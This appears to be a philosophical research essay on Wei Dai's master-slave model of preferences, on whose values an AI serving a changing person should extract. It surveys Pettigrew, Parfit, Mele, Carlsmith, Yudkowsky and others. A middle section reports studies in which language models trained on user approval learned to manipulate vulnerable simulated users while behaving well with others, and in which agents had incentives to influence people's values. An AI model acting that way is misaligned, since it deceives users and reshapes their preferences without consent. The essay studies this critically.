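### Picking a date

A simple remedy is to fix the date in advance. If a machine always used the preferences people had on their thirtieth birthdays, for example, it would return the same answer whenever somebody ran it. But the answer would still depend on an accident of timing, because the surgery could have come a week before the birthday or a week after. Whoever picked the date would also be deciding the answer, unless there were some independent reason to prefer that date.

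There is little reason to use the preferences a person had early in life. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a draft of a book published the following year, quotes two philosophers on ambitions they had abandoned. Derek Parfit most wanted to be a poet when he was young, and Richard Hare wanted to drive trains when he was a small boy. Both wondered whether the old desire still gave them any reason to act. A machine that used childhood preferences would have made Hare a train driver, even though he no longer wanted to be one.

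A person has the most experience to draw on at the end of his life, but his preferences then may be a poor guide to the values he held for most of it. Pettigrew discusses Bill, who has been an atheist all his adult life and has always valued facing death without religious comfort. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. A machine that used his final preferences would discard decades of conviction because he was afraid for one night.

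Pettigrew doubts that Bill's values have changed. He thinks fear has disrupted the usual connection between Bill's values and his actions, much as an open box of chocolates can disrupt that connection in a dieter. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, whose values did change. She is an atheist who converts after standing in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* day after day, and calls for a priest when a car accident on the way home leaves her dying. The distinction seems right, but it doesn't help with Dai's agent, whose values do change each time the master operates.

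### Averaging over a life

Another remedy is to average all of the slave's preferences. The table shows the result if the mathematician loves mathematics for half of his life and philanthropy for the other half, and the result if he loves mathematics for 80 per cent of it.

| Future | Half his life as a mathematician | 80 per cent of his life as a mathematician |
|---|---|---|
| High office | 3 | 1.2 |
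| Obscure mathematics | 5 | 8 |
| Respected professorship | 4.5 | 6 |
| Anonymous giving | 6 | 3.6 |

The machine chooses anonymous giving when the weights are equal and obscure mathematics when mathematics has 80 per cent of the weight (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8). The two futures tie when mathematics has five-ninths of the weight, or about 56 per cent. No weighting of the two slaves selects the professorship, the in-between option, so averaging only determines which slave gets his favourite.

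If the machine can predict the rest of the man's life, its answer no longer depends on the day someone runs it, but it does depend on how long he lives. Suppose he loves mathematics from the age of 20 until he is 60 and philanthropy from then on. If he dies at 70, mathematics takes up 80 per cent of his adult life and wins. If he lives past 100, philanthropy takes up more than half and wins. What he wants at 25 would then depend on whether he dies in an accident at 70.

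The averages also treat a point as worth the same to both slaves. If the mathematician cared more intensely, so that each of his points was worth 1.3 of the philanthropist's, obscure mathematics would win even if both slaves had the same number of years.

### A person as a group

Pettigrew's method is the most developed version of averaging. He had spent years trying to decide whether to adopt a child, and he expected becoming a parent to change what he valued. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he describes himself as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decisions for now, but on behalf of the whole group.

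Each self has a utility function, and the group's utility for an outcome is a weighted average of theirs:

U(outcome) = α₁U₁(outcome) + α₂U₂(outcome) + … + αₙUₙ(outcome)

The weights, α₁ to αₙ, are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The person then chooses the option with the highest expected group utility. Pettigrew averages the selves' values but not their beliefs. He thinks that a sensible person's present beliefs already take account of what their earlier selves learned, so the person can rely on those beliefs, but that their present values don't incorporate their other selves' values in the same way.

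The weights needn't match the number of years each self lasts. Pettigrew argues, for instance, that we may owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for us. In his example, Blandine spent her youth preparing to be a musician, and studied hard at school so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and became committed to particle physics, which she now has a chance to study because of that work. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to let what one wanted ten years ago influence a decision. But Pettigrew compares Blandine with Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up a great deal for her education and wanted her to go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to give her grandmother's wishes some weight, so he thinks Blandine can do the same for her earlier self. He also argues that benefiting from such sacrifices can create an obligation.

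If the mathematician's theorems earned the reputation that later helps him raise money for the poor, the philanthropist might owe the mathematician something too. But he could acknowledge the debt and still give his money away, since the mathematician's values would prevail only if they had more than five-ninths of the weight.

Pettigrew doesn't require people to weight all their selves equally, partly because equal weights can reward them for changing their values to suit their circumstances. In his example, Aneri is choosing between working as a conservation officer and joining the police. She values some independence, so she would score conservation work at 6 throughout. She scores police work at only 2, but there is evidence that police training makes people value conformity more, and she expects to score it at 18 once she has adapted. If she has one past, one present and one future self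 and weights them equally, police work averages (2 + 2 + 18) ÷ 3 ≈ 7.3, which is higher than 6. She should join the police if her future self's weight is more than one quarter. In a more disturbing example, a person living under oppression could do better by learning to approve of it than by reducing it.

The same thing could happen to the mathematician if a machine could influence his values early in his life. If it prevented the surgery, he would love mathematics throughout, and obscure mathematics would average 10. If it made him a philanthropist immediately, giving would average almost 10. Either average would be higher than the 6 it could get by leaving his values alone, and the machine would have no reason to care which he became.

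Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are close to our present ones. This makes it harder to justify selling out, but it brings back Dai's objection when we extract preferences. Suppose the slave always gives 70 per cent of the weight to his current values. Obscure mathematics then beats giving by 7 to 4.4 before the surgery, but loses by 3 to 7.6 after it. The answer still depends on when we ask him, just as it did when we ignored the other self entirely.

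Pettigrew doesn't consider this a failure, because he is advising someone who has to choose now, and he doesn't think that person must agree with their later self. Many decision theorists regard such reversals as irrational because they can cost money. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a theatregoer prefers *Hamilton* in the morning and pays a little for a ticket to it instead of taking a free ticket for *In the Heights*. By the afternoon he prefers *In the Heights* and pays to switch, so he ends up with a ticket he could have had for free. Pettigrew replies that no alternative preferences would have done better in every situation. If the theatregoer had preferred *In the Heights* all day, he would have saved the money, but if the morning had been his only chance to choose, he would have missed the show he wanted then.

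This is a good defence of someone whose tastes change during the day, but it doesn't help a machine that will extract the mathematician's preferences once and act on them for decades, because the machine has to choose one week's weighting over another's.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that Pettigrew's theory puts almost no rational constraint on the weights, so people can't work out what to do from the theory alone. One of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that in retirement he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should commit the money because his present values deserve more weight. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money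 to portraits. Burri thinks it would be at least reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. The theory allows this, but only because it constrains the weights so little. Burri still recommends the book, since she doubts that decision theory can do much better.

### The Russian nobleman

Pettigrew's emphasis on closeness of values comes partly from a story in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years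 later he has lost them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

Normally, the person you make a promise to can release you from it. Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably feel that the middle-aged landowner can't release her, because she made her promise to somebody else, the young socialist. The two have the same body and name, but they share too little for one to speak for the other.

This suggests that a person's earlier values can still have a claim after the person no longer holds them. In Dai's story, the altruistic slave programs an AI that resembles the nobleman's document, except that no one has the wife's power to revoke it.

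But our reaction to Parfit's story depends partly on our sympathy for the peasants. We could reverse the story, as Burri reversed Fernando's, so that a hard young landlord fears that age will make him generous. He signs a document that will keep the land from the peasants forever, and makes his wife promise never to help him revoke it. Twenty years later, he begs her to let him give the land away. Few people would want her to refuse, although the young landlord has disappeared as completely as the young socialist did. We seem to favour whichever man we like better, as we do in judgements of the true self. The length of time and the distance between the two sets of values don't explain the difference in our reactions.

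Binding a later self can also be very unpleasant for him. If the mathematician arranges a lifetime of obscure mathematics before the surgery, he gets the future he scores at 10, but the philanthropist he becomes has to live in it and scores it at 0. It might be kinder to prevent the change in values.

### Protecting the present values

Several of Dai's readers discussed protecting the slave from surgery, and one asked what would happen if the agent were a boy. Putting the slave above the master would leave him forever valuing sweets and Xbox games and thinking girls were icky. People generally think their goals improve as they grow up. The reader concluded that the master should keep shaping the slave until it matures.

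Another reader replied that the boy may not see it that way. This reader was glad he no longer obsessed over Xbox games, but said that for the person he had been fifteen years earlier, the changes were a disaster, "tantamount to death". He added that adults turn children into normal adults whether the children like it or not.

The adult's satisfaction can't settle this, because it is one of the results of the change. Pettigrew gives the example of choosing between a spy thriller and a romantic novel. He knows from experience that whichever he picks will absorb him so much that he will be glad he picked it. His expected gladness can't be a reason to pick the thriller, since it is equally a reason to pick the romance. Pettigrew has also discussed a similar problem with nudges, which are small changes in how options are presented. A common test of a nudge is whether the person nudged approves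 of it, but if the nudge changes their values, they may approve only because it worked.

The child's protest isn't conclusive either. He can't yet appreciate much of what he would give up by staying a child, and some of his new interests will come from learning about the world rather than from having someone rewrite them. The reader who wanted to wait for maturity was probably relying on this difference. But Dai's master keeps operating after maturity, whenever circumstances change, and it may turn a man of sixty from mathematics to politics for the same reason that it turned a boy of twelve from football to mathematics.

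If losing your values is like dying, protecting them looks much less arbitrary. A lifeguard who rescues the swimmer in front of her isn't unfairly favouring him over people who might have existed if he had drowned. By the same reasoning, a machine that finds the mathematician the week before the surgery should protect him, and one that finds the philanthropist two weeks later should protect the philanthropist. Each would get a life he scores at 10. But a change of interests leaves most of a person's memories, habits and friendships in place, so the comparison with death seems exaggerated for most adults, including the mathematician. Without that comparison, protection strengthens Dai's objection, because it makes the effect of an accident of timing permanent.

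Some people also want their values to change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and considers joking with friends a waste of time. He would still like to value frivolity a little more, and he expects he would if he spent more time with his friend Gail. A machine that protected Giang's present values would frustrate his wish to change them slightly.

A third reader imagined the opposite case, in which the slave has come to dislike modification itself but doesn't know that it has a master. He thought an AI that cared about the slave should protect it. This is the strongest case for protection, since the slave needn't infer from its love of mathematics that it should resist losing that love. But the master presumably installed the dislike of modification too, perhaps because people trust a man who sticks to his principles. The master could remove that dislike before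 changing anything else, and an AI that arrived between the two steps would find a slave who loved mathematics and didn't mind losing that love.

### Machines that influence the people they serve

A machine that acts for someone over many years may change that person's preferences, even if no one intends it to. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a related problem with a machine's own values. An agent that is still learning its values has a motive to manipulate the learning, because the values it will learn may conflict with those it has now. The paper also gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids this problem.

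The usual mathematical models of a machine that serves someone assume that the person's reward function never changes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues used a model in which it can change over time and the machine's actions can affect how. They showed that methods built on the usual assumption can reward a machine for influencing people in ways those people may not want. They then compared eight objectives that allow for change, and every one either gave the machine an incentive for undesirable influence or made it too cautious.

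Several of their objectives resemble the remedies for Dai's problem and can be tested on his agent. If the machine uses the mathematician's initial values, it keeps giving him obscure mathematics after he no longer cares for it. If it judges each moment by the values he has at that moment, it can do well by giving him values that are easy to satisfy. It could instead use the values he would have developed without the machine. But without the machine, the master would keep operating on him as usual, so the machine would adopt whatever values the surgeries gave him.

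A more cautious machine would act only when every version of the person would prefer the result to what would happen if it did nothing. Among the four futures, the two slaves agree only that anonymous giving is better than high office. If the man were heading for office, the machine could divert him to giving, but it couldn't help him with any other choice among the four.

Some experimental evidence suggests that training can produce unwanted influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to get it through manipulation. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with the others. The users weren't real people, and gaining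 a user's approval is much easier than changing what he wants from life. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that a machine rewarded for satisfying people will leave their preferences unchanged.

### Where the values came from

Protecting the mathematician's present values assumes they are worth keeping, even though the master installed them last year. Someone might prefer to count only the values that are the slave's own, or at least to give implanted values less weight.

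Frankfurt's view of the willing addict suggests that a desire's history makes no difference to whether it is the person's own. *Three Concepts of Free Action* (1975) makes an exception for someone whom another being manipulates from moment to moment, because that person's life would lack any internal connection and he would be more like a puppet. Dai's slave isn't a puppet in this sense, since the master may leave it alone for years while it makes plans and carries them out.

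In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele challenged Frankfurt's position with a story about two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because that is the life she has chosen. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers secretly give Beth the same values as Ann overnight. Beth wakes up keen to work, thinks over her values and wholeheartedly approves of them. She and Ann are now equally satisfied with their values, but Mele thinks only Ann's are autonomous. The brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life, she didn't arrange it herself, and she can't in practice get rid of the values it gave her.

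In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman judges whether a desire is autonomous by the person's attitude to how it developed. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development when he attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted had he done so. He must also have been minimally rational, not deceiving himself, and able to reflect properly. A man who takes up philanthropy after reading about malaria could easily pass, because he can understand how the reading changed him and be content with the change.

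The mathematician is in Beth's position, except that the master, a part of his own mind, plays the dean's role. His love of mathematics and his later philanthropy both fail Mele's test, because the master's surgery bypasses his reasoning, he never asked for it, and he can't undo it. His philanthropy probably fails Christman's test as well, because the man who loved mathematics would have resisted becoming someone who would give it up. His love of mathematics may also fail Christman's test, if the master put it in place of an earlier passion.

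Beth's case is disturbing largely because of what the dean took from her. She had a life with several interests, and we can imagine restoring it by reversing the brainwashing. If we undo the mathematician's latest surgery, however, we find only the values from the one before. If we go back far enough, we reach a slave that wants only to feel pleasure and avoid pain, so nobody has suppressed a more authentic person.

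A strict test would therefore leave the slave with almost no values. The four futures contain equal amounts of pleasure and pain, so the slave would rank them all the same. Discounting the implanted values instead of deleting them doesn't help. If we count each of them at half strength, every score in the slave's columns falls by half and the order stays the same. The discount matters only when the futures also differ in pleasure or pain, which then count for more relative to the implanted values.

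People have more say over their values than Dai's agent does, since they can reason about them and sometimes change them as a result. But nobody chooses their upbringing, so a strict enough test of where values came from would exclude most of what people care about too. Mele's and Christman's tests are more lenient. An ordinary upbringing can pass Mele's because it needn't bypass a child's developing abilities, and Christman's because the adult may not object to how it went. This makes the tests plausible for people, but they leave nothing to extract from an agent whose every interest came from surgery.

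Looking for values that never change might be a way to avoid questions of history. In February 2026, a LessWrong post, *Whence unchangeable values*, asked why some human values seem unchangeable. Its author couldn't decide to desire his own misery, for example, though other things he wanted for their own sake seemed to come and go. One reply offered Dai's model as a possible explanation. Like some of Dai's readers, the author took the master to be evolution, and he objected that if he wants pizza for dinner, evolution can't suddenly make him want burgers. That is true of evolution, but Dai's master is part of the person's mind and could make that change within minutes.

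In the toy agent, the slave's unchanging values are the same two that survive the strict test, pleasure and the avoidance of pain. These values give no reason to prefer theorems to philanthropy or the reverse, but on them alone a fifth future, a lifetime of wire-heading, is better than the other four. The man would be horrified, but his horror wouldn't count under a strict test because the master put it there.

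## Telling the conscious part about the master and asking it to choose

Averaging the slave's values or protecting them leaves it ignorant of its master. Yudkowsky's question in the comments on *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, about what the slave would want done if someone told it, suggests a procedure:

1. Tell the slave that it has a master, what the master wants, which interests the master installed and why, and which surgery comes next.
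2. Give it time to think, ask questions and hear arguments.
3. Have it score the four futures again, and record which of its old interests it keeps.
4. Ask how much it wants the master to get, and whether it would concede this out of sympathy or out of prudence.

A slave might make concessions out of sympathy, because it cares whether the master gets what it wants, or out of prudence, because the master can hurt it. To tell these motives apart, we can ask the slave to choose again on the assumption that the machine will protect it from the master. Only the concessions made out of sympathy should remain. One of Dai's readers mentioned a less obvious motive, a rule from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge that says roughly to treat those weaker than you as you would like those stronger than you to treat you. This rule might appeal to a slave that has just gained power over its master with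 the help of a machine much stronger than itself.

Suppose the mathematician keeps his old scores but adds the master's, counting each of the master's points as *w* of his own. His scores and the later philanthropist's would then be as follows.

| Future | Slave who loves mathematics | Philanthropic slave |
|---|---|---|
| High office | 10*w* | 6 + 10*w* |
| Obscure mathematics | 10 | 0 |
| Respected professorship | 7 + 6*w* | 2 + 6*w* |
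| Anonymous giving | 2 + *w* | 10 + *w* |

The mathematician switches from obscurity to the professorship when *w* is above one half, and the philanthropist switches from giving to office when it is above four-ninths. They choose the same future only when *w* is above 1.75, and that future is high office. They would then have to care almost twice as much about the master's points as about their own. So with ordinary sympathy for the master, the answer still depends on which week we ask.

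### What people would want if they knew more

Philosophers have used a similar idea to define what is good for a person. Peter Railton gave a well-known version in two 1986 papers, *Facts and Values* and *Moral Realism*. On his account, your good is roughly what you would want your actual self to want if you were fully and vividly informed about yourself and your situation and made no mistakes in reasoning. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real one to want clear fluids. The informed Lonnie is giving advice, which can differ from what he would want for himself. For example, an expert has no use for a beginner's textbook but might want his ignorant self to read one.

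Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied similar reasoning to a very powerful AI. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. In a sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky called this sense of wanting "volition". He proposed that the AI act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together, so far as their wishes then agreed.

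Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation. Spread is large when a person might end up wanting any of several things. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is today. He thought spread and distance should weaken an instruction to do something much more than a warning not to do it. Under that rule, the mathematician's informed self could more easily veto a lifetime of obscurity than demand a lifetime in office.

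Another of Yudkowsky's examples is closer to Dai's agent. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. This is a rationalization of his hatred for Steve, though Fred sincerely believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition, even leaving aside the harm to Steve. More generally, a desire should count only if Fred would want it to count.

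A procedure that begins by asking the conscious part which desires to include favours the slave, because the Fred who decides is the one with the conscious moral beliefs. Nobody consults Dai's master, which would presumably want its desire for status to count.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, explained why anyone would go to so much trouble by imagining a genie that enforces your moral principles throughout the universe, exactly as you state them. If you tell it to minimize suffering, it may painlessly kill everyone. If you tell it to satisfy human desires, it may rewire people to be satisfied with lying quietly on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm recommended ideal-preference theories as a promising alternative. The rewiring example also applies to disclosure, since a machine rewarded for satisfying the slave's informed preferences would have an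 incentive to present the facts in whatever way made those preferences easy to satisfy.

### The informed self as a stranger

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubted that one person could have all the information these theories require. To compare two lives fairly, you need to know what each is like to live, and some lives depend on ignorance of the others. Sobel's example is an Amish person who doesn't know what other options her society offers. An adviser who has experienced many different lives can't learn what hers is like, because he can't share her ignorance.

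The same thing happens to the mathematician on a smaller scale. He has loved theorems without suspecting why, and he can't return to that ignorance once he knows about the master. He may be unable to judge how good his life would have been if he had never found out.

One possible fix is to let the adviser live each life, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that someone who had been through this would be a reliable judge. He also worried that a vastly better-informed adviser might see his ordinary self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and wish that self dead.

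Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) questions the adviser's authority. How someone responds to a fact depends on his temperament and concerns, and appreciating every possible life would require him to change these. He might become so different that his original self would have no reason to take his advice. Špecián similarly argues that a wine connoisseur isn't just a beginner with more information, because she ranks wines differently partly as a result of tasting them differently.

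Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) gives an extreme example. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that compute something the ordinary Carlsmith has no concept for. The giant says that what they compute is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could choose a world of happy puppies instead, and he can't tell whether the giant has seen something precious or gone wrong.

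Telling the slave about its master is much less ambitious, because the man learns some facts about himself and his temperament can stay as it is. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested going further cautiously, through small improvements that each help us choose the next. The commenter admitted that even the simplest improvements involve value judgements, and that different improvements could shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

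Carlsmith also thinks the order of the small steps may determine where someone ends up. Suppose the mathematician first sees what a malaria charity does with its money, is deeply moved, and only then hears about the master. He may decide that mathematics was vanity and that the charity was his own discovery. But if he learns the same facts and hears about the master first, he will know that a sudden passion for philanthropy is exactly what the next surgery would feel like, and he may distrust the same emotion.

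The master can still interfere during this procedure. It can make the slave feel pain whenever the slave thinks about the master, or operate on the slave between the disclosure and the answer. It could also install gratitude, so that the slave reported warm sympathy for the master in step four. We couldn't detect this by asking the slave whether it approved of how it had reached its answer. Carlsmith points out that someone who could brainwash you into wanting only paperclips could probably also make you regard the process as seeing the light.

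Suspending the master as a precaution while the slave thinks might not work. If Hanson is right that neither part can function without the other, the slave might not care enough about any question to finish thinking about it. The machine could instead leave pleasure and pain running and block only the surgery. The slave would then reflect with whatever values the master had given it by that day, so the timing would still matter.

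### When the mathematician finds out

If the disclosure goes smoothly and the mathematician learns that the master planted his love of number theory to win status, does that give him a reason to drop it?

It might if his love were a belief. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Richard Joyce imagines you discovering that you believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo because you took a pill that makes people believe it. The pill would have worked whether or not he lost, so you should stop relying on the belief until you have other evidence.

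Moral beliefs seem open to the same kind of doubt. Suppose a man thinks inheritance tax is theft, then learns that his parents drilled this into him to protect the family estate. His belief might still be true, but he should look at the arguments again, because his parents' motive had nothing to do with whether the tax is just. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) raises this doubt about evaluative beliefs in general. If there are truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, and natural selection shaped our values for reasons unrelated to those truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched them.

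But a love of number theory can't be true or false. As Carlsmith notes, if there is no independent truth about someone's values, we can't complain that a process fails to track it.

The mathematician's love of mathematics may come with beliefs, though, and he will have to give up some of them. He can no longer think that he chose mathematics after weighing the alternatives, or that no part of him cares about applause. His belief that he has a talent for it is safer, because a master looking for status had good reason to choose something the mathematician could excel at.

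Some people would drop the interest anyway. One of Carlsmith's characters, Betty, is passionate about a cause but would reject the passion if she learned that it came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. If the mathematician despises status-seeking, he may react the same way, and disclosure will have given him a reason to leave mathematics. But that reason depends on his contempt, which the master may also have installed, since people admire those who seem indifferent to status. He would then be using one implanted value to reject another. An equally well-informed mathematician without that contempt could keep doing mathematics without making a mistake.

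The philanthropist gets a much clearer reason to change his choice. Suppose he has no fortune to give away, so he is running for high office, which he scores at 6 because of the good he could do there. He then learns that the master will delete his altruism as soon as his position is secure. If he now expects to do good for one year instead of thirty, office might be worth only 1 to him, and he should prefer the professorship, which he scores at 2. His terminal values haven't changed, but like Fred, who asked for the wrong box, he was mistaken about which option would serve them. The master would get 6 from the professorship instead of 10 from office, so it has a strong motive to interfere with the disclosure.

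Carlsmith suspects that people find ideal reflection attractive partly because they confuse it with this kind of correction, where someone already has clear ends and only needs the facts. In most of his other examples, including Betty's, the person has to choose between conflicting attitudes, and more information may not be enough to decide.

Dai's readers argued about how cleanly anyone's values can be separated from their beliefs. One pointed to the Time Cube theorist, whose notorious website claimed that each day is really four simultaneous days. If we removed his delusions, there might be very little left of his values, and no uniquely correct way to work out what he would want. Another reader thought it was a mistake to look for the separation in the person. He compared it to asking for the yield strength of a car, since yield strength is the stress at which a material permanently bends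 and a car has many parts with no single value. He thought a good method for making a mind wiser might take in all the messy details and still be simple, and that the distinction between beliefs and desires would belong to the method. The first reader liked this idea but thought the work might turn out more like medicine, which uses many techniques to heal people and has no unified theory.

### Who decides what counts

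Someone has to decide how long the slave thinks, what it hears first and whether the master may interfere. The reader who told Dai that we take whatever preferences we want was comfortable with someone making these choices. If he met aliens with minds divided this way, he would extract the preferences of whichever part he found most appealing, even if that meant neglecting or destroying the other. He expected to like the slaves better, and thought most of them would have some empathy for their masters' values.

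He may be right that no fact forces him to care about one part more than the other, but that doesn't mean every choice would count as helping the agent. Yudkowsky jokes in the 2004 paper about a program that imagines replacing Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from its waving leaves. The programmer can call the result Fred's volition, but Fred would object. Choosing whom to serve doesn't let the extractor decide whether the result is what they wanted. This rules out the potted plant, but it doesn't settle the choice between the master and the slave, because each has preferences that a machine could serve or frustrate.

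Porter's observation that a physical description of the world contains no preferences is more radical, since it suggests the extractor can't find any until he has interpreted that description. Someone replied that we know how to turn a utility function into a physical object, by programming an AI to pursue it, so in principle we could work backwards from an object to its utility function by comparing the object with every possible implementation of every utility function. But a human being isn't a neatly built AI and wouldn't match any of them. If we allow flawed implementations, we need a theory of which features are flaws, and "One agent's bias is another agent's heuristic." Armstrong and Mindermann later made much the same difficulty precise.

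Another reply began with the thermostat, whose physics closely fits a rule for reducing the gap between the actual and desired temperatures. For harder cases, we could draw a boundary around the agent and compare what happens in its surroundings with and without it. If the difference looks like a push towards some state of the world, the agent prefers that state.

In Dai's agent, this depends on which part of the agent we consider and for how long. The difference is more theorems if we consider only the slave during the year it loves mathematics, but more status if we consider the whole man over forty years. Choosing between these is another form of Dai's original question about whose preferences to extract.

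Porter's defenders made the general version of this objection, that the physics doesn't determine the boundary. Their opponents answered that some interpretations are plainly better than others, as Newton's mechanics is better than Aristotle's, and that the result might depend very little on where we start. This seems right about thermostats, but even in the toy agent, where we know everything, two reasonable boundaries lead to different results, obscure mathematics and high office.

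### No rational agent inside

Disclosure also assumes that the slave will have an answer once it knows the facts. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, attacked a similar assumption in economics. Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without them. According to Infante and colleagues, this pictures the person as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a shell of faulty psychology. The economists assume that this inner agent has complete and consistent preferences that don't vary with irrelevant details, but they don't explain how it reasons.

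One of their examples is a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Students who had received a coffee mug and could sell it back gave it a median value of $7.12. Those who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning the mug for a few minutes hardly seems a good reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from this which price was the mistake.

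The fourth step of the procedure could have the same problem. A machine might promise the slave a life of mathematics and ask how much of it he would give up for the master. Or it might promise him the professorship and ask what he would give up to return to obscurity. If he is like the students, he will tend to hold on to whichever he thinks he already has, and he won't be able to work out which answer to trust just by knowing about the master.

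A defender might identify the inner agent with System 2, the deliberate part of the mind. Infante and colleagues reply that System 2 evolved later, as an addition to automatic processes that could already control an animal's behavior. There is no obvious reason to expect System 2 to work out a full set of preferences by itself. The same doubt applies to the slave if it represents the reflective part of a real person.

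Infante and colleagues had criticized the work of the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who answered that we can correct people's preferences without supposing that anyone has an inner rational agent. A woman might care about her health, know that sugar binges damage it and regret every one. We can reasonably say that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante and colleagues acknowledged that Hausman didn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking.

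Hausman's reply works for this woman because her concern, her knowledge and her regret all support the same answer. The mathematician has nothing comparable to guide him about the master. Dai's slave had never heard of the master, and Dai gave it no view about how much the master should get. Even if the slave's preferences were perfectly consistent, it might have no value for *w* until we asked.

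### Making up one's mind

Carlsmith thinks much of ideal reflection is like this. He examines the view that what is valuable for you is whatever you would care about after some ideal process of reflection. If people were like an AI with its goal written in a known place in its program, we could read the goal and skip the reflection. People have no such place, so the process has to determine what their values are, and we need a way to choose the process.

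We could choose the process without consulting the person, but then our own values would affect the choice, for example when we decide that he should answer when calm rather than when passionate. We could use the process he favours now, but he may be torn about that too, and he would have no way to discover that he had favoured a bad one. Or we could use the process he would favour after ideal reflection, but that is circular.

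Carlsmith considers two replies. The first is that most reasonable processes might reach roughly the same result. The second is that we can live with the disagreement if they don't. For example, if hardly any informed version of you wants to spend your life eating as many bricks as possible, then doing so would be a mistake, even if those versions disagree about everything else.

In the toy agent, the second reply has very little agreement to rely on. Before disclosure, the two slaves agreed only that anonymous giving is better than high office. After disclosure, they still agree on this if *w* is below two-ninths, disagree about it between two-ninths and four-ninths, and both prefer office above four-ninths. So what they agree on depends on how much sympathy they feel for the master.

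Carlsmith suggests that a person eventually has to choose, and that the choice partly creates his values instead of discovering them. Imagined wiser selves can advise him but can't bind him. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject that self.

This is reassuring for the friend, who can think again next year, but the machine will consult the mathematician only once. If he sets *w* at 0.6, the machine will make him a professor. If it waits two weeks and the philanthropist sets *w* at zero, it will help him give his money away. Neither man gets a fact wrong, so the machine can't appeal to what he wanted all along.

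## Reasons for a compromise, and reasons against

A machine that serves only the slave will get a different answer whenever the master changes what the slave wants, and one that serves only the master may keep a man in office for thirty years while he consciously wants to do mathematics. A compromise would at least give something to both. Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* attributes this answer to Hanson, who gave some reasons for it in a few short comments in 2009.

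### Peace instead of war

Alexander had linked Hanson with the Cynic's Theory, the view that the drinker really prefers to drink. Hanson answered that he had never argued that the unconscious was right and the conscious mind wrong. He wanted people to look for a compromise and make peace between the conflicting parts of themselves. He had recently argued for this with several people at a meetup, and all of them preferred what he called "vigilant internal war".

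His reply to Dai describes what peace would involve in the toy agent. The master is slow to notice when it should change the slave's values, and it changes them imprecisely, so the slave spends some time on goals that no longer serve the master. The slave also suffers because it can't anticipate the changes. For example, the mathematician might work on a textbook for six years and lose interest during the last chapter. Hanson's compromise is a slave whose values are closer to the master's and so need adjusting less often. The slave could keep its illusion of control, which he thought mattered to the slave but not to the master.

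Suppose the mathematician loved work that other mathematicians use, and so liked the professorship best. He would take it without surgery, and the master would get a value of 6. If an opening appeared in politics, the master would still want to operate, because political office is worth 10 to it, but until then it would have less to correct.

Hanson recommended that the slave change its values to be closer to the master's, in exchange for a more predictable life. Dai had asked about a slightly different compromise, one that combines the two sets of preferences as they already exist.

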